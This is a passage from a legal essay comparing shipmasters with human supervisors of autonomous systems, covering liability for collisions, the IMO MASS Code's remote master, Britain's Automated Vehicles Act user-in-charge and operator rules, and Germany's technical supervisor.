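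The Comité Maritime International expects more accidents at sea in which everyone involved can show that they took proper care, or in which the victim cannot prove otherwise. English law calls a collision that reasonable care could not have prevented an "inevitable accident", and the victim bears the loss. This problem could arise during only part of a voyage, because a ship may have a human supervisor in the harbour and permission to run without one on the open sea. The legal position would then depend on when the collision happened.

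### Judging the machine like a person, or dropping fault

Huberman's remedy is to judge the machine's outward behaviour by the standard of a reasonable person. If a reasonable driver would not have turned across the cycle lane, the shuttle committed a wrong, and whoever deployed it has to pay. Nobody needs to understand the software or find a careless engineer. Machines would be agents only in the sense that their actions could make somebody else liable. Huberman does not want to give them rights or make them legal persons. William Widen and Philip Koopman's "computer driver" is a related idea for self-driving cars.

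This would help the cyclist with the mirror, since a careful human driver would presumably have seen him. It would not help a cyclist whom even a careful driver would have hit, but in English law that cyclist could not win a negligence claim against a human driver either. The driverless bus therefore leaves him no worse off than a bus with a driver would, and the Comité Maritime International thinks victims of autonomous ships should be able to expect at least that.

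Shipping law has some precedents for attributing fault to a thing. The 1910 convention on collisions refers to the fault "of the vessel" rather than of a person, and some countries treat a hidden defect in the ship as such a fault. In The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships Be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes*, Sir Nigel Teare, a former English admiralty judge, goes further and suggests that an error by the ship's AI might count as "negligent navigation by the computer", just as if the officer of the watch had made it. But he was describing a possible defence for shipowners. Negligent navigation makes a shipowner liable to the owner of another vessel the ship hits, but under the Hague-Visby Rules it can excuse the same shipowner from paying for damaged cargo. Treating the computer as an officer could therefore leave cargo owners uncompensated even when the other vessel's owner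 is compensated.

Judging machines in this way also remains mostly a proposal. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that employer-style liability seems extremely well suited to AI but has so far been rejected or received little attention.

The alternative is to make the owner strictly liable. The Comité Maritime International calls this the cleanest solution, though it also requires the most work from regulators. It puts the cost on the party that uses and benefits from the technology and can do the most to prevent accidents. The objection is that applying it only to autonomous ships would be unfair, because if two ships behaved identically, only the owner of the one without a crew would have to pay. Owners might also be tempted to hide that a ship was running autonomously when it hit something.

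Both problems come from having separate rules for machines and people. In Germany, the keeper of a road vehicle is strictly liable whether or not it has a driver, so the keeper gains little by pretending that someone was driving. A general rule of this kind is less likely at sea. The IMO rejected an attempt at a broader liability regime in 1997.

A court could also compromise by presuming that the owner was at fault unless the owner proves otherwise, but an owner who shows that a software supplier made the mistake might still escape liability. Another compromise would be to require so much testing and updating that almost any technical failure would count as the owner's negligence. Comité Maritime International doubts that this would still be negligence in any normal sense, because owners cannot know or control everything in the software they buy.

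According to the University of Deusto's *A Deusto doctoral highlights the need to reform maritime law* (2026), Aitor Dominguez's doctoral thesis concludes that liability will stay with the shipowner because AI has no legal personality. That explains why nobody can sue the software, but it does not by itself give the victim a claim against the owner. Where liability depends on fault, the victim still needs one of these reforms. Which one legislators choose matters less to the supervisor, since under either Huberman's rule or strict liability the cyclist could be compensated without proving that the supervisor was careless.

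### Rank, expertise and time

Masters have usually done many of the jobs they supervise. A master who does not like the ship's course can ask the officer on watch about it, and may notice from the answer that the officer is tired or confused. The shuttle supervisor may never have driven a bus, and she cannot question the software while the shuttle is turning.

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that an operator can be responsible for a system's decisions only if she is substantially involved in them and has the expertise to assess them. They describe a person who presses a button every time a light comes on. Even if the light stands for a grave decision, pressing the button does not improve the decision or make the person meaningfully responsible for any resulting harm. Experts, like other people, tend to give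 too much weight to a machine's output, sometimes against their own better judgement.

Real involvement is also expensive. If the shuttle supervisor had to approve every turn, she could look after far fewer buses, and the company would lose much of what it hoped to save by removing the drivers. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that close human control and a very high degree of autonomy are incompatible. This may be too pessimistic about a supervisor who only handles a few foreseeable emergencies, but it is accurate for one who is supposed to check everything.

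Machine supervisors may have much less time to act than shipmasters. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each have twenty minutes to avoid a collision if they notice each other at ten nautical miles. The shuttle supervisor had four seconds. A person supervising AI agents may have no useful time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that these agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, often together with other agents, and that an emergency off-switch or an attempt to undo their actions may not work. An agent that pays a company's invoices could send money to hundreds of wrong accounts before anyone had read the first entry in its log.

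Masters, too, sometimes have only seconds to react. Courts can allow for this when they judge what a master did in a sudden emergency, as *The Tasmania* illustrates. But excusing an occasional mistake is different from designing a job in which every emergency is over before the person can react.

A lack of authority creates a similar problem. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that in highly automated systems, an operator's duties may not match her actual influence on what happens. The shuttle supervisor is in this position if she has to keep the cyclists safe but is not allowed to take a bus out of service when its cameras are dirty.

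The supervisor's lack of time and authority is not a reason to make her pay damages. If anything, she has a better case than a shipmaster for not paying, because she had less control over what happened. But it does undermine the claim that she has serious duties she can actually perform. The company might then use the comparison with a shipmaster to make a weak safeguard look like a strong one.

### The surgeon as captain

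Being a shipmaster does not in itself provide insurance. Shipowners had to organise mutual clubs to supply it, and governments had to agree on treaties that require it and channel claims away from the crew. These rules were not written for everyone who now affects a ship's course. The 1976 cap on liability, for example, does not normally protect the manufacturer of the navigation system.

A shuttle company could promise to pay any compensation a court ordered its supervisor to pay. She would be wise to accept, but the cyclist could still sue her, and the promise would be worth little if the company went bankrupt.

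American courts once used the analogy of a ship's captain to reach the opposite result. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an obstetrician delivered a baby by caesarean section, and an intern then injured the baby's eyes with silver nitrate, a routine disinfectant. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the obstetrician could be liable for the intern's negligence, although the intern worked for the hospital. The court compared the surgeon's "complete charge" of the operating room to a captain's command over everyone on board, and thought such control essential because an unconscious patient needs a high degree of protection.

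The "captain of the ship" doctrine was popular in the 1950s. It drew on an older rule about "borrowed servants", under which someone who temporarily directs another employer's worker can be liable as if he were the employer. There was also a practical reason for it. Many hospitals were charities, which the law protected from patients' claims, so the surgeon was often the only person worth suing.

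The doctrine misdescribed a shipmaster's liability. If a sailor carelessly drops a crate on a dock worker, modern law normally makes the shipowner liable as the sailor's employer, while the master is liable only for the master's own mistakes. The Pennsylvania court borrowed the idea of the captain's authority and added a liability that a real captain does not have.

The doctrine lost support as states abolished the protection for charities and patients could sue the hospital instead. A 2001 Wisconsin case involved a surgical pad left inside a patient after nurses miscounted the pads. The hospital belonged to the county, and a statute capped its liability at $50,000. The patient wanted the surgeon to pay as well, though nobody claimed the surgeon had been negligent. Like several other state supreme courts before it, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin declined to adopt the doctrine.

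Mrs Adler sued the master of the *Himalaya* for much the same reason that patients sued surgeons. When the law or a contract protects the organisation, an injured person sues whoever appeared to be in charge. Supervisors of machines face the same risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis in which Fink warns that human overseers may become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent.

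### Dogs, employees and commanders

Other comparisons avoid some of these problems but create new ones. Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* likens a person who uses an autonomous weapon to a dog owner. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a British military ethics tool, develops the comparison, in which the owner must train and restrain the dog and is accountable if it unexpectedly attacks someone. Like software and unlike a sailor, a dog cannot commit a legal wrong, so holding the owner accountable does not require finding that the dog committed one.

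But the person holding the lead may not be the owner. In the ethics tool's example, someone looking after a neighbour's dog is accountable for what it does, though the neighbour shares the accountability if he failed to mention that it hates postmen. The example helps explain the position of a manufacturer that does not tell the shuttle company how slowly its software recognises cyclists. It gives the supervisor less protection than she needs, because she is more like a dog walker whose employer gives her six dogs to control at once.

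The comparison with an employer is more useful for identifying who should pay. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, notes that an employer can legally control an employee without dictating every movement. Similarly, a company can control a vehicle by determining the risks it poses, even if nobody is steering. Soh finds this kind of control in manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and consumers. In the shuttle case, the company would be the employer, with the supervisor and the software both working for it. That seems right, but it leaves open what the supervisor should do when a bus starts to turn.

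Disputes about a military commander's responsibility are usually about blame or punishment rather than compensation. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow much as Lauwaert and Oimann do, by pointing to the commander's choice to activate the weapon. Even if this is correct, it applies to whoever activates the system, so it does not cover the shuttle supervisor, who has only a stop button.

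Maritime law also lets a claimant sue the ship itself, rather than its master, and ask a court to arrest it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers applying this procedure to AI agents. It could be useful if an agent's owner has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies. But arresting a ship works because the court can sell it, and an AI agent might have nothing worth selling.

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, look instead at Roman law on businesses run by slaves. They are interested in how it had several remedies side by side and adjusted them gradually, as it became clearer which risks the slave's owner should bear and which the people who traded with the slave should bear. They do not offer Roman law as a blueprint, since slaves were people who could think and feel.

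### What the comparison with a master requires

To be protected from paying in the way the argument proposes, the supervisor needs the following:

- The victim can get compensation without proving that she was careless.
- Whoever is liable has insurance or enough money.
- The law prevents the victim, the company and its insurer from recovering the money from her, except where she caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

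A machine supervisor's duties resemble a shipmaster's only if she has the training, information and time to perform them, and the authority to refuse to run a machine she considers unsafe. She does not need to control the machine's every movement, since no master controls a ship's every movement.

A supervisor may have legal protection or real authority, but not both. If a statute shields her but she has to watch six buses and react within four seconds, she rightly does not pay damages, but she has about as much command of the buses as a passenger sitting next to the emergency brake. If she has real authority but no statute protects her, she is in the same position as the master of the *Himalaya* and has to hope that the injured person can sue the company instead.

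## The master of an autonomous ship

A growing number of crewless and remotely operated ships are being tested around the world. The master may sit in an office ashore while software steers, which makes the job much more closely resemble the shuttle supervisor's. The first worldwide safety rules for such ships, in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, date from May 2026. They still require a human master for every ship but leave other law to determine who pays after an accident.

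### The master's position under the Code

The Code covers cargo ships that fall under the SOLAS convention and have functions that software or people ashore can perform. IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, describes these as ships of over 500 gross tons on international voyages. The Code's provisions use "should" rather than "must" because governments can still choose whether to apply it.

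Every autonomous ship should have a human master, whichever functions the software performs, and the master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times". The master may work on board or at a remote operations centre, a place ashore from which people can run some or all of the ship's functions. If anyone else is on board, the master should be too. Many early autonomous ships will therefore have a traditional master. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. Under the Code, its master would have to stay on board with the crew, but might be asleep while the bridge is empty.

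The rule about people on board fits badly with rescue at sea. A master ashore still has to help people in distress, so the Code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for survivors to talk to the remote operations centre. But once a survivor is aboard, the rule, read literally, requires the master to be there too, which the drafters can hardly have meant.

The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may command. According to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, a working group of three IMO committees agreed in 2023 that a master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at once "under certain conditions", and left the committees to define those conditions. The Code does not list any. Under the Code, only one master should be responsible for a ship at any given time, though several may take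 turns during a voyage. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate staffing document for each, and every flag state concerned must approve its plan for sharing out the watches. If a centre approved for one ship wants to add a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

A flag state could therefore reject an arrangement like the shuttle company's, with six vehicles to one supervisor, but the Code does not specify how many ships are too many for one master. Emergencies make that limit hard to set. If one of a master's four ships catches fire, a colleague at another workstation can handle alerts from the other three. Transferring command of those three takes longer, because the new master should have enough time to learn about each ship and its situation first.

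The master's powers are extensive:

- The software may not use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has checked and approved it.
- The master should receive alerts at all times, including a warning when conditions call for a departure from the plan.
- The master should have the means to intervene when necessary. The controls for overriding the navigation software should be simple, independent of that software and immediate in effect.
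- In an emergency, the master and other designated people should be able to take control until it is over.
- The company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority.

This is far more authority than the shuttle supervisor has. The Code also calls for crew and remote operators to have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control, although it gives no figure for either. A less realistic provision is that the same people should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without putting the task at risk, which nobody can do when the connection has failed.

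In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from a draft, sees a contradiction between defining autonomous functions as needing no human intervention and requiring humans to oversee them. She doubts that a completely autonomous function is possible under such rules. Baum and Laux's distinction makes the contradiction milder, because a ship can steer without waiting for approval while a person keeps the power to stop it. But Friedman is right that the rules leave little room for ships that nobody watches.

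The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group is due to meet in December 2026 to start planning a period in which governments gain experience with the Code. Work on a binding version follows in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Panos Stavrakakis, a captain whom IMarEST interviewed, expects shipowners to take up the technology slowly, so there may be little experience to learn from by 2028.

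### Who pays when the master is ashore

The master's responsibility under the Code is role-responsibility. The Code has no rules on compensation, so national law and other treaties determine whether anyone is liable to a victim.

Moving the master ashore should not change the owner's vicarious liability much. Comité Maritime International's *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024) explains that this liability normally depends on the task a person performs rather than on their location.

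The owner's liability is less certain if it hires another company to run the remote operations centre, as the Code allows. English law does not normally make owners liable for contractors they chose carefully, so an owner might hope to avoid liability by outsourcing the work. The Comité Maritime International thinks this would be a major change to maritime law and does not expect it. That prediction is reasonable, but a statute making owners liable would protect victims better.

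If an autonomous ship loses its satellite connection and hits a yacht, the owner may be able to show that neither the owner nor the master could have foreseen the failure, and perhaps that there was no choice of satellite provider. The Comité Maritime International finds it hard to justify making the owner pay in such a case if liability depends on fault. The owner of a ship with an officer on the bridge does not have this excuse, because the officer can keep a lookout without a satellite connection.

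Treaties already impose strict liability for oil pollution, wreck removal and injuries to passengers, and Comité Maritime International assumes that they apply however the ship is operated. A master who commands a laden tanker from shore should therefore still be protected by the 1992 oil pollution convention, which bars claims against the crew. The bar also covers anyone outside the crew who "performs services for the ship", which should include a master who works for a separate remote operations company. For other damage, such as a sunken yacht, the master would be as exposed to claims ashore as on board.

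For collisions, one of the options in the submission borrows from product liability. The owner would have to pay if the ship was defective, meaning that it did not offer the safety that the maritime world could reasonably expect. The owner would have to meet this standard on every voyage, so a ship that was safe five years ago could become defective because its owner had not installed updates. The victim would not have to find a careless person, but would still have to show that the ship had malfunctioned, since an accident alone does not prove it.

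Proof of a malfunction would probably come from the ship's records. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the software's decisions. Companies should keep them for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The Code does not mention giving them to victims, and a bereaved family may not find a lawyer within 30 days.

### Bad navigation or an unfit ship

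If the software's mistake damages cargo, the owner's liability may depend on whether a court treats the mistake as negligent navigation or as a sign that the ship was unseaworthy. The Hague-Visby Rules excuse the carrier for negligent navigation, but not for damage caused by its failure to take proper care to make the ship seaworthy before the voyage began.

The Maritime Executive reports that Sir Nigel Teare suggested a computer could be guilty of negligent navigation while discussing the container ship *CMA CGM Libra*. In 2011 the ship left the channel at the Chinese port of Xiamen and ran aground. The owner asked the cargo owners to contribute to the cost of saving the ship and cargo. Some refused because there had been a defect from the start in the passage plan, the officers' written plan for the route and its hazards. Three English courts, the last of them the Supreme Court, agreed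 that a defective passage plan can make a ship unseaworthy.

If software produced the same bad plan, Teare thinks that the owner might have a better defence. It could argue that the defect arose before the software came under its control, or that the software had made an error of navigation, as an officer might. A court would then ask whether the owner, by monitoring the software carefully and skilfully, should have realised that it was unfit for its purpose. Teare suspects that this kind of negligence will be difficult to prove. The possible results for the owner are:

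| How the court sees the error | Damaged cargo | Damage to another vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent navigation by the computer | Owner does not pay | Owner pays, if the law treats the computer like an officer |
| Unseaworthy ship, careless owner | Owner pays | Owner pays |
| Unseaworthy ship, careful owner | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay, unless liability is strict or a defect counts as the ship's fault |

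The comparison with an officer is imperfect because a competent officer can make an isolated mistake, whereas software that misreads a certain pattern of lights will probably misread it again. The flaw was also already on board when the ship left port, so most of the software's navigation errors could count as defects in the ship too. This would help cargo owners if the shipowner had ignored a warning from the manufacturer or put off an update, but not if even a careful shipowner would have missed the flaw.

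The Code may also make cases like the *CMA CGM Libra* easier to decide. Since the master has to verify the voyage plan before the software may use it, the owner could not blame a bad plan entirely on the software. The court would ask whether a competent master would have noticed the mistake. Masters may find this uncomfortable, because someone who has checked many good plans will be tempted to approve the next one without reading it closely.

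### Whether the flag state answers for a remote master

After a serious accident, another country may want to hold the flag state responsible under international law. A merchant ship's master is a private employee, and international law does not normally attribute a private person's conduct to a state. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a flag state is liable if it fails to take proper care in regulating its vessels, but that a vessel's breach is not automatically the state's.

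Many countries give masters public powers, such as the power to detain a dangerous person on board. A master who uses these powers is arguably acting for the flag state, which supports attributing those acts to that state. But steering a ship is not a public power, and a remote master has nobody to detain if no one is on board. The argument for attribution is therefore weaker for a remote master than for a traditional one.

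The flag state's own actions are easier to criticise. Under the Code, the flag state or an organisation it recognises certifies the ship and the remote operations centre, and the flag state approves the staffing. If it had allowed one master to command ten ships in crowded waters, another country could object to that decision without attributing the master's mistakes to anyone. The flag state may also find it difficult to supervise the centre. The law of the sea requires it to exercise jurisdiction over its ships' masters, but its inspectors cannot enter an office in another country without that country's permission.

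Friedman raises the related problem that a spill caused by software might not count as marine pollution, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea. Some of states' duties to prevent pollution might then not apply. Such a spill seems likely to count, though, because the definition includes what people introduce "indirectly", and people built the ship, loaded the oil and sent it to sea. Friedman also points out that states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels, and that keeping a human in charge might help solve the problem.

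### A collision after a lost connection

Porter and colleagues test their scheme on a hypothetical collision. A crewless ship loses its connection to the people monitoring it and switches to autonomous mode. Its collision avoidance fails and it hits a crewed vessel, killing people aboard. Suppose the ship followed the Code and its master was ashore and worked for the shipowner.

Under the Code, a single failure should not break the connection. If the connection breaks anyway, the ship should respond as its designers planned and tested, which may include entering a "fallback state" such as stopping at a safe distance from other ships. The plan could also be to sail on autonomously, so the switch to autonomous mode is not necessarily a mistake. But after the switch, the master is responsible for a ship they can neither see nor steer. This duty fails Porter and colleagues' own test that a responsibility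 should be achievable. The master can achieve other tasks, such as approving the route and monitoring the quality of the connection before it breaks, and telephoning the coastguard afterwards.

If liability to pay depends on fault, the tasks and liabilities divide roughly as follows:

| Party | Tasks | Liability to pay | Liability to punishment or sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master ashore | Approve the voyage plan, respond to alerts, intervene while connected, call for help | For the master's own negligence | Possible prosecution or loss of licence for the master's own breach |
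| Shipowner | Provide a safe ship, enough trained people and workable procedures | For its own negligence and vicariously for the master's | Possible prosecution, fines or loss of certificates |
| Connection provider | Keep the service at the agreed standard | Mainly to the owner under their contract; to the families only if national law allows a negligence claim | Possible penalties from its regulator |
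| Software developer | Design and test the software, explain its limits, correct known faults | For negligence, or for a defective product where the law covers software | Possible, if it broke safety law |
| Flag state | Check the ship and the centre, approve the staffing | Depends on national law; possibly to another state for its own lack of care | Not normally |
| Crewed vessel's master and owner | Keep a lookout and follow the collision rules | For any negligence that contributed, with the owner vicariously liable for the master | Possible for their own breaches |
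| Navigation software | Detect the other vessel and avoid it | None | None |

Liability is very sensitive to small changes in the facts. If the master had ignored twenty minutes of alerts showing that the connection was getting worse, the master would probably have been negligent. The owner would be vicariously liable, and its insurer would probably pay the families. If the master had approved a route through a crowded fishing ground where the ship was not approved to operate, the negligence would have occurred hours before the collision, and it would hardly matter that the master was powerless at the end.

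Now suppose that the connection failed without warning and the software mistook the other vessel's lights for lights on the shore. The master did everything properly and is not liable. The owner may have chosen a reputable system, tested it and installed every update. The families could still sue the developer, but the mistake may stem from work that hundreds of programmers did years earlier. Comité Maritime International warns that in some countries the time limit for such a claim may expire before the accident happens. The families could be left without compensation, although the crewless ship plainly caused the deaths.

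The crewed vessel may also be at fault. The Comité Maritime International gives the example of an autonomous ship that correctly keeps its course and speed until a crewed vessel suddenly turns in front of it. Even a strict liability rule would probably need an exception for such a case, at least when the crewed vessel's owner is the claimant. The family of a sailor who was asleep in his cabin would have good reason to object if the exception also applied to them, because he did not make the turn.

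### What a master ashore can see

The master may have too little control even while the connection works. Albrecht and colleagues argue that meaningful human control is unworkable in some maritime uses because bandwidth is low and people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which is known as automation bias.

Each problem makes the other worse. A master on the bridge who doubts the radar can look out of the window or ask the lookout. A master ashore with a poor connection may have no live video, only a chart with symbols placed by the ship's software. The Code has designers rank the data in advance so that the most important gets through first when bandwidth is limited. This is sensible, but if the software has classified a fishing boat as a buoy, the master may receive only the symbol for a buoy. A master who already tends to trust the display then has no independent evidence of the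 error.

This is a convincing objection to relying on a remote master in a busy strait, where the situation changes quickly and a wrong symbol can be fatal within minutes. It is less convincing on the open ocean, where ships often have a long time to react and many broadcast their position and course, which gives the master a second source to check. A ship can also slow down while the master waits for better information, although stopping in a narrow channel endangers the ships behind it.

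Albrecht and colleagues' argument does not rule out more distant control, in which people decide where and when the ship may sail by itself. The Code requires each ship's documents to describe where its connection is good enough and what traffic it can handle. A master who knows these limits and can refuse to approve a voyage that exceeds them has real authority over the ship, even if they cannot check every turn. Where the connection is poor and the traffic heavy, the master could insist that someone take command on board.

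## Self-driving vehicles: laws that give a person duties and lift some liabilities

A master ashore still depends mostly on maritime law written for crewed ships. For road vehicles, Britain has passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets rules for the person who sits behind the wheel while software drives. The Act builds on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the two public bodies that propose law reforms in Britain. Under the Act, the person behind the wheel cannot be guilty of an offence because of how the vehicle drives itself, but keeps many of a driver's other duties. A separate 2018 statute covers compensation for victims.

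### The user-in-charge

A user-in-charge is someone in a vehicle who could take control of it but is not doing so, because a government-authorised self-driving feature is switched on. In a car of ordinary design, this is the person in the driving seat. Someone in a control room cannot be a user-in-charge, so the shuttle supervisor does not qualify.

Suppose a commuter lets his car drive itself on the motorway. If it speeds, or drives so badly that it kills someone, he commits no driving offence. He does not have to watch the road. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), he may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when he has to take over. He may not sleep or use his mobile phone.

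He must also be sober and hold a driving licence, since he may have to drive at short notice. He has to insure the car, secure its load, make sure children wear seat belts, pay tolls, park legally, and report accidents. Most of these tasks are achievable in Porter and colleagues' sense, because they do not depend on how quickly he can react to the software.

The Act makes it an offence to use a self-driving vehicle if, when the feature was switched on, it would have been obvious to a careful user that the vehicle's condition made it dangerous. If the commuter sets off with a ladder badly tied to the roof and it kills a motorcyclist, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, whereas the commuter commits no driving offence if the software causes the death by changing lanes carelessly.

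The immunity has four exceptions:

- The car has properly demanded that he take over, and the time for doing so has run out.
- He has left the car parked or stopped illegally.
- The car has entered a road without the required toll or charge being paid.
- He has tampered with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it is not authorised to, or knows that someone else has.

The first exception is the most important, because it depends on who can prove what happened within a few seconds. To rely on the immunity in court, the commuter has to prove that he was the user-in-charge and that his time had not run out. His best evidence would be the car's records of when the feature was on and when it issued the demand. Without access to those records, an innocent user could have difficulty establishing his immunity.

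A *transition demand* is a demand from the car that a person take over driving. The Act requires rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that any legal user can perceive the demand and has enough time to take over, and that the car keeps driving safely meanwhile and copes safely if nobody responds. The Law Commissions wanted a demand that a deaf person looking away from the dashboard would notice, for instance through vibration.

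Standards and laws differ on whether the commuter must also react to events such as a burst tyre or an ambulance siren when the car has not demanded that he take over. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond to an evident vehicle failure, German law expects a response to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects one to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected all of these requirements for Britain. Even attentive drivers often cannot cope with a burst tyre, and someone who is allowed to ignore the road may not hear a siren. Research has found that people are worse at monitoring a task passively than at doing it, so it would be unfair to tell the commuter he can relax and then punish him for missing something.

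### The company that answers for the driving

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. The Act gives this company general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

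If the commuter's car runs a red light, a regulator therefore deals with the company. It can order changes, impose a fine, or suspend the authorisation. It can also issue a *redress notice* requiring the company to compensate road users for loss, damage or annoyance. Penalties aren't automatic. The Law Commissions explained that a company would not simply receive the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction, because the aim is to find out why the car stopped there and prevent it from happening again.

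The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false information about safety or withholds information it must provide, unless it can show that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or fourteen if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Since a company cannot go to prison, regulations may require it to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information. The nominated person is also guilty if the company commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. So are senior managers who agree to the offence or knowingly let it happen.

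Nomination resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, a promise to take the blame for whatever a machine does, in that the person must consent and accepts responsibility in advance. But nomination is much fairer, because the nominated person answers only for information they can check, and can escape conviction by showing that they checked it properly.

The scheme may not satisfy a victim's family who want someone punished. A human driver who kills through carelessness commits a crime, but a company whose software makes the same mistake may not have committed one if it was honest with the regulator. A response to the Law Commissions' consultation said that the public has a strong desire to criminalise bad driving. The Law Commissions argue that companies will learn more from accidents under a no-blame approach. This is plausible, but it depends on the regulator having enough expertise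 to tell an honest mistake from a concealed one.

### When nobody in the vehicle is in charge

Driverless shuttles need a second kind of responsible organisation, a licensed operator. Under the Act, the operator's general responsibility is to detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator can be the same company as the self-driving entity. It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. It is also an offence to cause or permit such unlawful use, so a manager could be guilty. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is again life imprisonment.

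The operator's staff do not have to watch the road. The Law Commissions expected them to respond when the vehicle reports a problem, breaks down or has a collision. The Act goes further: a vehicle counts as travelling "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. If the six shuttles are safe only because the supervisor watches for cyclists and presses a stop button, they cannot be authorised. British law would therefore remove the most unreasonable of her tasks, because the company would have to buy shuttles that are safe without her monitoring.

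A remote assistant would still have many tasks, though the Department for Transport says these should not be critical to safety. There is no official figure yet for how many vehicles one assistant may support. The Law Commissions noted that floods, queues at petrol stations or protests on motorways could make many vehicles need help at once, so an operator has to staff for peak demand.

The Act's immunity does not cover the supervisor, because she is not in the vehicle. Regulatory penalties fall on her employer, but the cyclist could still sue her for negligence.

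Investigators can also make her explain herself. They can give the company a notice requiring it to get her to attend an interview, and once she knows of the notice, she commits an offence if she refuses to attend or answer and has no reasonable excuse. But prosecutors generally cannot use her answers against her in a criminal trial, except for certain offences such as lying to investigators. This restriction separates answerability from punishment better than most of the philosophical proposals do, but it doesn't separate answerability from compensation because it applies only to criminal proceedings.

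### The insurer pays first

If the commuter's car causes an accident while driving itself and injures a pedestrian, the motor insurer must compensate her directly under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The commuter can also claim for his own injuries, although an ordinary motor policy does not normally cover the driver's injuries. A court may reduce an injured person's compensation if their own carelessness contributed, for instance if they had not installed a software update.

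After paying out, the insurer can try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable. The Department for Transport's examples are another driver who was at fault and a manufacturer whose product was defective. Recovering money from manufacturers may be difficult. The Law Commissions identified problems with how product liability law treats software, but concluded that solving them was not essential before self-driving vehicles came into use. Until those problems are solved, motor insurers could end up paying for software mistakes and passing the cost on through higher premiums.

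The commuter's statutory immunity from prosecution does not protect him from claims for compensation. The 2018 Act leaves other people's liability in place, so it does not channel claims away from him as the oil pollution convention does for a tanker's crew. If his badly tied ladder had contributed to the accident, the pedestrian could in principle sue him. She would have little reason to, because the insurer has to pay her anyway, and the policy must cover the human driver as well as the software. Like most shipmasters, he is therefore protected from paying in practice, though not by a statutory immunity.

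### Progress by late 2026

Most of this scheme is not yet operating. Under the 2024 Act, the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government opened a consultation on a draft in June 2026, as Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers who summarised the consultation, wrote that it would close on 9 September and that no vehicle was yet on the list of those covered by the 2018 Act's insurance rules. Further regulations are due by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. There will therefore probably be no users-in-charge for some time.

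The draft principles do not address handing control back to a person, which the UK government has left to other parts of the framework, as its consultation document *Automated Vehicles* explains. In a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, the government asked whether there should be a fixed minimum time for taking over and, if so, how long. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reported that the government had not published a response by August.

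Passenger services have progressed faster. The rules on permits for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. In London, the government can grant a permit only if Transport for London consents. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) criticised Transport for London for not saying when it would publish guidance on when it would consent. Leggett (2026) had reported the start of a service in September in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, but the committee still described driverless vehicles on London's roads as a prospect.

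### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 statute on driverless vehicles, now sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, restricts them to approved areas. Section 1f gives the technical supervisor, whom such vehicles need instead of a driver, four main tasks:

- When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it may not perform on its own, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, the supervisor assesses the proposal and approves it if it is safe.
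- When the vehicle signals that its driving function should be switched off, the supervisor does so immediately.
- The supervisor evaluates the vehicle's reports on its own technical condition and takes any safety measures they call for.
- When the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, the supervisor contacts the passengers and does what is necessary for road safety.

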